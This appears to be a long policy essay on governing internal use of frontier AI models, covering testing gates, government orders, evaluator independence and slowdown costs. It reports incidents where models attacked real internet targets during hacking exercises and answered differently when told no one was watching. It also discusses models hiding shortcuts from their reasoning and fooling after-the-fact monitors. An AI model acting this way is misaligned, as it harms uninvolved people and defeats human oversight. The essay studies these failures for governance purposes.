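In its first report, in July, Anthropic covered three of the incidents and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The developer at first misread what had happened even with a full record of the model's actions and written reasoning, which is more than someone deciding whether to approve a model usually has.

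The researchers also restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. With clearer signs that its environment was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once it saw clues that the attack was unauthorised.

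An internal research model stopped its own attack after it identified the target as real, but in most of the reruns it continued. Anyone who relied on the one good run to decide whether to deploy the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its safety.

Anthropic says that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

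This supports both sides of the dispute. The new test picks out Mythos 5 very clearly, so a gate that included it would probably have stopped the model. But Anthropic knew to write the test only because the break-ins had already happened. Companies should keep adding tests for past failures, but the next model may still fail in a new way.

One of the four incidents involved a failure to look at results. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026, before Anthropic published its February risk report on that model, but the company didn't find it until August. Better tests wouldn't have helped, because someone had to read the transcript to find the break-in.

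These incidents are also limited evidence about ordinary internal use. The models had been told to attack something, and the cyber safeguards used on released models were off. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although only about 2% of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

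Safeguards outside the model might also have been enough. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A safety case that relied on containment, with a check that the containment was real, could have held even if the company had completely misjudged the model's character. But some new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the same biased reasoning misled them. Outside evaluators can test a company's monitoring directly, so that approval doesn't have to depend on the company's own opinion of it.

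### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident the same month. AISI deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

AISI reviewed 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knows of no harm that resulted, and couldn't tell how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

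In October, AISI followed this up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked about it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The result undermines any test that consists of asking a model what it would do. In a safety case, a model's correct answers about right and wrong can't serve as evidence of how it will behave ten hours into a difficult task.

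It also differs from Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 did stand down when the evidence was clear enough. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different scenarios, but a gate that used only one scenario would have given a different picture of the model depending on which one it used. I would want to see several scenarios before believing any general claim about what makes a model stop.

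Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but their outputs also more often stated that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an older and a newer model both attack half the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If the older model recognises 20% of its tests and the newer one 80%, the older model will attack in 40% of tests and the newer one in 10%, solely because the newer one recognises more of them.

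Tests can also overstate the risk. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Perhaps they would have behaved better on the real internet, in which case the 30% figure is too high. I wouldn't rely on this, because Mythos 5 had said much the same thing about its surroundings when they were real.

Comparing only the runs with no mention of a test would help somewhat, but models don't always write out their reasoning. AISI's result is still evidence that the newer models are better, but it is much weaker evidence than the attack rates alone suggest, so a gate should require both numbers.

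### Evidence from a model's reasoning

Many tests and monitors depend on reading what a model writes as it works through a task, and training could damage this evidence. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning too, the model might learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 80 of which appeared in its reasoning, and 90 afterwards, 20 of which appeared. The shortcuts visible in its reasoning would have fallen by 75%, but the total would have fallen by only 10%, and the number left out would have risen from 20 to 70.

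Anyone who looked only at the model's reasoning would see a large improvement. A fall in openly discussed misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence for approving internal use unless the developer can also show that training did not reward or penalise the reasoning. An embedded evaluator could check this in the training records.

A model's answers can also depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the possible harm from its break-in, the model was more likely to acknowledge some if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly encouraging such reasoning.

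Examining a model's internal activity could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Amodei's position relies partly on how well developers can do this.

In the September assessment, interpretability evidence "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings didn't always match its internal state. This evidence was a useful addition to the reruns, but it wasn't enough on its own to justify approving or rejecting a model. For now, a safety case can cite such findings as one source of evidence among several. If the case depends on them, the model isn't ready for work in which a failure would do serious damage.

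### Results that would change minds

Most of this evidence comes from failures, which makes it harder to judge the tests fairly. Companies investigate when a model does something their tests missed, but they usually have nothing to report when the tests were right.

Forecasts would be a better guide. Before staff got a new model, the testing team would write down how often it expected each kind of incident and give the forecast to embedded evaluators. Three months later, the evaluators would compare it with the company's incident records. Suppose the team had forecast that the model would try to get around restrictions 100 times per million outputs. If the monitors found 90 attempts, the forecast would have been close, but if they found 2,000, it would have been wrong by a factor of 20. The forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that each model will behave like the last one,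 because otherwise the tests have added no useful information.

I don't know of a developer that has published a record like this. Building one would take time, since five companies that each produced a major model every 110 days would add only about 17 comparisons a year. The record would also omit models that failed the tests, unless a small group used them under close supervision. Westover argues that companies shouldn't wait for a mature science of risk assessment before slowing down. That argument is persuasive given how slowly the record would grow and how much models now change in a year.

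A good record would mostly be evidence about common, clumsy failures. It would be much weaker evidence about a scheming model, which might cause no incidents until it had an opportunity worth taking. To check whether testers can catch such a model, one team could train hidden flaws into some models and leave others alone, and a second team could decide which to approve without knowing which had flaws. In Lamerton and Roger's small version of this experiment, auditors who could only question the model mostly missed its hidden loyalty. If testers started catching nearly all such flaws in frontier models, including kinds they had never seen, I think that would seriously weaken Westover's claim that nobody can make a compelling safety case. If testers kept missing them, Amodei's thresholds would need a fixed wait or cap as a backstop for as long as that continued.

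Neither result would answer the magic-box argument, because a company with perfect tests could still have its model stolen or be unable to stop in time.

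## Disputed point: whether companies or governments should have the final say

When tests leave it unclear whether staff can safely use a model, the developer nearly always makes the decision at present. The dispute is about whose decision should stand if the developer, an independent body and a government agency disagree.

The case for giving developers the final say is that they know their models best and can act fastest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests within six hours of the alert that led it to discover the Hugging Face break-in. An agency that first had to ask for the logs would probably have taken longer.

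An independent body has less to lose than the developer by refusing a deployment, because it doesn't need the model for its own research. Developers also don't always volunteer what they know about their safety practices and testing, according to a California expert report described in eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

The people a dangerous model could harm never agreed to the risk, and only governments have the public authority to force an unwilling company to stop. A commentary in Just Security therefore calls for binding review of frontier models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to such ideas in May 2026 by arguing that any government choke point will eventually become a tool of political power.

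### How developers have treated their own rules

The table lists some of the better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Company | What happened | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | Google | Missed: released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it | The release was experimental |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Rewrote: allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment |
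| May 2025 | Anthropic | Kept: applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model needed them |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic | Missed: ran no bioweapon filters on its contractors' conversations | It disclosed the lapse itself |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote: moved its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry | If it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace |
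| August 2026 | OpenAI | Kept: tightened controls on Astra before concluding that the model had reached the top threshold | It could not rule out that the model had reached it |
| September to November 2026 | OpenAI | Partly kept: promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators, then signed narrower agreements | Access depends on what each assessment needs |

Both companies deserve credit for acting before they were certain. But the commitments they kept delayed them by weeks at most, while the ones they rewrote could have held back a model for much longer. In May 2025, Anthropic kept one commitment and rewrote another, narrowing its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A company that has the final say over a model can usually change the rules for that model too.

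Companies reasonably fear falling behind less careful rivals, but this is a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for letting each one decide.

These cases are a biased sample. Nobody reports the weeks when a company follows its rules, and outsiders learn of many lapses only because the company discloses them. Anthropic and OpenAI appear most often partly because they publish the most. Elon Musk's xAI, which publishes less, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months.

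In September 2026, after identifying six more incidents, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting such incidents to the public, with outside auditors for the complicated ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that efforts like this are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill.

### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The director of the National Security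 Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also does not limit what a developer's own staff do with a model before or during those 30 days.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive to cut off every foreign national's access to the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

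This is probably the closest the US government has come to controlling internal deployment, and it restricted access by nationality instead of by risk. An American engineer could presumably still give Mythos 5 broad permissions and leave it running overnight, while a Canadian safety researcher could not use it at all.

According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. MeriTalk reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely, and that access began to return the next day.

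Outsiders can't tell from this who was right. The stronger safeguards suggest the government had found something worth fixing, but a company that has lost its main products for 18 days might agree to changes it considers unnecessary. Written findings would have helped settle the question.

On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's case, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

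OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the president could block one company's model and approve a competitor's without giving reasons.

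The review of GPT-5.6 also shows the limits of controlling release. Within days of the broad release, agents running on the strongest version, Sol, took part in the Hugging Face break-in while OpenAI was testing them internally with some safeguards switched off. A review of the customer version could easily have missed this danger.

### A secret framework and a weakened testing centre

The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the participants' identities and the legal basis. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Its grounds included national security and confidential business information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House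 Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a test of hacking ability would help companies train their models to pass it, and might also help attackers. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether it covers internal use.

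The government's own experts have lost influence. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it in April, then replaced him while he was still starting the job. His successor resigned after a few months.

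In May, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, sources told CNN. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.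 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's results.

The government has a conflict of interest too, because it wants to use these models. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations. The NSA's director also decides which models the framework covers. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model for itself may be strict about who else gets it but much less strict about how the developer's staff build the next one.

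All of this evidence comes from one administration over about seven months, during which it mostly improvised with powers designed for other purposes. The evidence shows that the government can stop the use of a model within hours, which no outside evaluator can do. But it is weak evidence of how an agency with its own law, staff and budget would behave.

### Too few evaluators, with too many ties

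Independent evaluators might avoid both the company's conflict of interest and the government's, but there aren't many of them. The evaluation programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI currently rely on six organisations between them, and METR works for both. Giving five developers a resident team of six each would take 30 people, about as many as the federal centre employs.

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which helped investigate, replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

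None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and some ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. But a body whose decisions bind companies needs more distance from them than one that only gives advice. As long as companies control access to their models, an evaluator that used a veto could also lose access to the next model.

Larger firms could add staff quickly. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and leave out problems such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. An auditor trained on such tests would need to learn a lot before judging whether a model might sabotage research.

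### Would the proposed remedies work?

#### A defined process

Under the kind of administrative process that Amodei wants in law, the 12 June order would have come with a written finding and a deadline for Anthropic's reply. If the danger was urgent, officials could still have acted the same evening and given their reasons a few days later.

Tech Policy Press recommends using any threshold for triggering the process, whether public or classified, only as a first screen. Regulators would combine it with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for significant further training and incident reports. This would suit internal models because they change often.

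The June order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later another part of the government used export controls instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever power the government uses. This seems essential, because an official in a hurry will otherwise avoid these safeguards by choosing the power with the fewest conditions.

#### Assigned evaluators

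A government could license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund. Good evidence for this approach comes from environmental auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a system in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them centrally and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

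Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke. Assignment also needs a larger pool of organisations. If three of the six had ties to a company, only three would be left to choose from, and some of those might lack the right skills.

Someone also has to decide who gets a licence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's Senate Bill 813, hoped to become one of the private bodies that an earlier version of the bill would have authorised, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813*. By July 2026, lawmakers had amended the bill to focus on a state commission for AI safety standards.

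#### Courts

Courts can check whether officials had the legal power to act and gave honest reasons. Another commentary in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system with no basis in a statute would quickly fail in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In US law, such protections usually mean prompt decisions, quick court review and a burden of proof on the government.

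Courts can be too slow to resolve these disputes. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI both ended within three weeks, and a full lawsuit takes much longer. Protect Democracy had received none of the records two months after it sued. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security and have no special skill at evaluating safety cases. Courts are therefore better at preventing abuse of the power to stop a model than at deciding when to use it.

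#### Shared vetoes

The company, an evaluator and an agency could also share the decision, but the results would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each would independently object to half of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. If one objection were enough to block a model, they would block about 88% of dangerous models and 14% of harmless ones. If two objections were required, they would block 50% of dangerous models and about 0.7% of harmless ones.

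| Who can stop internal use | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 88% | 14% |
| At least two of the three | 50% | 0.7% |

Giving all three a veto would help less in practice, because they would rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from the company. If the veto were permanent, a single cautious or hostile body could also keep a harmless model from staff indefinitely.

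A reasonable compromise is to let any of the three pause internal use briefly. Only the agency could impose a longer ban, and it would have to give written reasons and allow an appeal. The company would still make routine decisions about small updates, which nobody else has time to review. This gives the government the final say in a serious dispute, but it requires an agency with more staff and independence than CAISSI has now. Until one exists, assigned evaluators with guaranteed access and the right to publish would probably be a safer first step than a broad new power for the White House.

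### What to look for over the next few years

Developers would have a better claim to the final say if they usually found their own failures first. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered their models' break-ins only after another company's disclosure. If companies found and stopped, say, nine of their next ten serious incidents before anyone outside noticed, and kept their thresholds unchanged as new models approached them, outside control would seem much less necessary.

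The most useful evidence that evaluators are independent in practice would be a case where one publishes a damaging report, the company changes its plans, and the evaluator still has full access a year later. Having two teams separately assess the same internal model would also help. If they often disagreed, it would be hard to justify giving either one a binding veto.

An agency would earn trust by publishing its reasons, treating companies alike and acting on models that only a company's own staff use. One order against a company on good terms with the White House would be stronger evidence of the agency's independence than several against a company that is not. The change of president in January 2029 will be another test. If an agency keeps its experts and standards under a new administration, it is probably following rules rather than a particular president's wishes.

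## Disputed point: whether the limits cost more than they protect

A limit on internal use slows the company that accepts it, giving an advantage to rivals that refuse it. It can also slow safety research. Charnock and colleagues count alignment and safety research among the privileged tasks that internal models perform, so a rule restricting those tasks would also restrict safety researchers unless it exempted them.

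### What critics fear

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that China would gain most from an American slowdown. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to a Fudan University summary, the company has warned that a developer that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

Delay could also hurt defenders. Partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, have verified 129,000 software flaws, a figure repeated in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026). If an approval gate had delayed the partners' access by a month, they would have found each flaw about a month later, giving attackers longer to find it first. But as claudenews points out, verifying a flaw doesn't fix it, so the number overstates the protection gained so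 far.

### What supporters hope to gain

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a lot from current models. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment. He also believes companies could coordinate a slowdown without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead.

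His own proposal would gain much less time than that. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the main milestones by roughly two to five months. A delay of a year or two would require a much longer wait, a deep cut in research computing or some other measure, and each of these would have greater drawbacks.

### How much staff gain from internal models

The best-known figure is the average fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from using Mythos Preview. The staff estimated this themselves, and people are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI but thought it had sped them up. AI has improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about today's models, but it is still a good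 reason to distrust self-reports. METR couldn't complete a follow-up, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so wouldn't join the control group.

Survey estimates of how much AI helps also depend on what respondents are asked. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month, METR (2026) also criticised the small staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its coarse questions and its framing.

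Company records give firmer evidence. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Engineers were also committing 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025.

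The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Adopters added much more code, and agent-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reversed later. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so some of the difference may come from other ways in which early adopters differed from the rest.

Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Google has said that AI generates half of its new code, but that doesn't show how much faster its research is going.

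### Why output per person isn't research progress

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

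Both figures could be right. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes about five and a half weeks, so it finishes less than twice as fast. Also, many of the extra experiments researchers can now run will fail. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

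METR's estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

AI may not explain all of the increase either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic's fast progress in the spring might have come from catching up after a slow period or from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the longer acceleration, but agreed that a slow period before late 2025 could make the increase look larger than it was.

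These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit would slow research. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's recent contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so losing that contribution entirely would slow Anthropic's research by about 40%. A waiting period would slow it much less, because researchers would keep the previous model and lose only the newest one's additional help. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up its research in line with existing trends, which suggests that this model brought no sudden jump.

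The speed-up in research is also part of the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress the company loses by waiting, and the more time the wait gives everyone else to prepare. A company can't fairly count the lost speed as a drawback while assuming that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

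### The lead over rivals

The best Chinese models, which are also the best that anyone can download, trail the leading American ones by months. Around the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap may have changed since then, particularly if research has sped up more at American companies than at their Chinese rivals.

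If the United States still leads China by about seven months and Chinese developers keep up their pace, it could wait 60 to 90 days and stay ahead, though the delay might use up most of the lead. A 14-day wait would use up about a month at most. A compute cap that delayed progress by a year would more than erase the lead.

This comparison probably overstates the loss, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' public models and published methods. If the leaders slow down, their followers may slow down somewhat too. Some delays also protect a company's lead by giving it time to secure its weights, since a thief who copied them could erase a seven-month lead in a day. Amodei may extend Anthropic's six-week training delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

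American companies are even closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a company that adopted a 90-day wait alone could easily lose first place. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that Amodei has therefore asked Congress to impose the same kind of brake on every competitor. A common rule would leave the companies' ranking much as it was. The companies can't easily agree on one themselves, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

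### Whether the United States can slow down alone

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. As part of this approach, Amodei supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If export controls on chips lengthen the American lead, companies can accept longer waits.

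Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

Lifland argues that domestic measures can't provide enough time, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary. The AI Futures Project therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

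Under that fallback, how much caution was feasible would again depend on the length of the lead. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China, as the third step of his September plan. The two disagree mainly about whether a slowdown at home is worth much without an agreement.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but questions how much depends on the American lead. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrates it, because it isn't clear how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, losing two or three months of the lead would be acceptable in exchange for better safeguards.

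On the available numbers, Amodei is probably right that the country can wait two or three months without losing its lead. But the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than that lead, so it would require a much larger lead or Chinese cooperation. This supports Lifland's view that domestic measures alone won't be enough.

### Exemptions for safety and defence

Amodei's waiting period restricts only capabilities research, so from the first day staff could use a new model for alignment work or to fix flaws in the company's software. A veto or a failed approval gate keeps the model from everyone, so either would need an explicit exemption for safety work.

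But an exemption gives a company a reason to relabel other work as exempt. Suppose a team uses a restricted model to build 2,000 programming tasks and describes them as a test for sabotage. If another team then trains the next model on those tasks, the restricted model has helped make its successor a better programmer. An exemption for defensive security has the same problem, because practice at finding flaws makes a model better at both attack and defense.

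There is no public evidence that a developer has relabelled work in this way, but outsiders have had little chance to look. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Nobody outside the company could enforce an exemption without that information, though dropping the check doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding anything.

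A rule could reduce the incentive for relabelling by restricting the results of exempt work as well as its purpose. Code, data and training tasks from an exempt project would have to stay out of capabilities research until the wait ended. Researchers could still use what they remembered, so the restriction would be incomplete, but embedded evaluators could check where files were used more easily than they could judge researchers' intentions.

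Exemptions for security work could cover specific jobs. Anthropic offers outside organisations separate kinds of access for defence, for authorised attacks on a client's systems and for specialised work. An analyst hunting for malware doesn't need all the access that a professional hacker needs. Claudenews worries that this system lets Anthropic decide what counts as responsible research. The conflict of interest would be worse if a company judged exemptions for its own staff, so a regulator should write the categories.

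### Which measures depend on the dispute

Staff attention is scarce, so measures that require more of it are likely to be more burdensome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A rule that sends more decisions to people adds directly to this burden, while automatic logging adds almost nothing.

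| Measure | Main cost | Does it depend on the lead over rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and a register of models | Storage and some work to set up | Hardly |
| Reports to regulators | Staff time, mostly every quarter | Hardly, if competitors can't read the details |
| AI monitors | Computing power | A little |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | Staff attention, while agents wait | Somewhat |
| Waiting periods | The newest model's help with research | Yes, especially if they last for months |
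| Compute caps | A large share of research | Yes |
| Vetoes | Anything from a few days to the whole use of a model | Yes, if they can last indefinitely |

Reports require little extra work, partly because companies already do much of what they involve. For example, Charnock and colleagues want companies to share scores on two tests of research and programming ability, which developers routinely run for public releases. Someone who thinks the United States is in a desperate race with China could therefore still support logs, registers and confidential reports.

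Requiring human approval for only a short list of sensitive actions is manageable, but requiring it for every code change would slow research far more than a two-week wait would.

The burden of vetoes is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how often an agency would use them or how long each would last. A 14-day suspension would be no more burdensome than the wait Anthropic has already accepted voluntarily. An indefinite ban on one company's model could make that company lose its lead, even if every other limit applied equally to its rivals.
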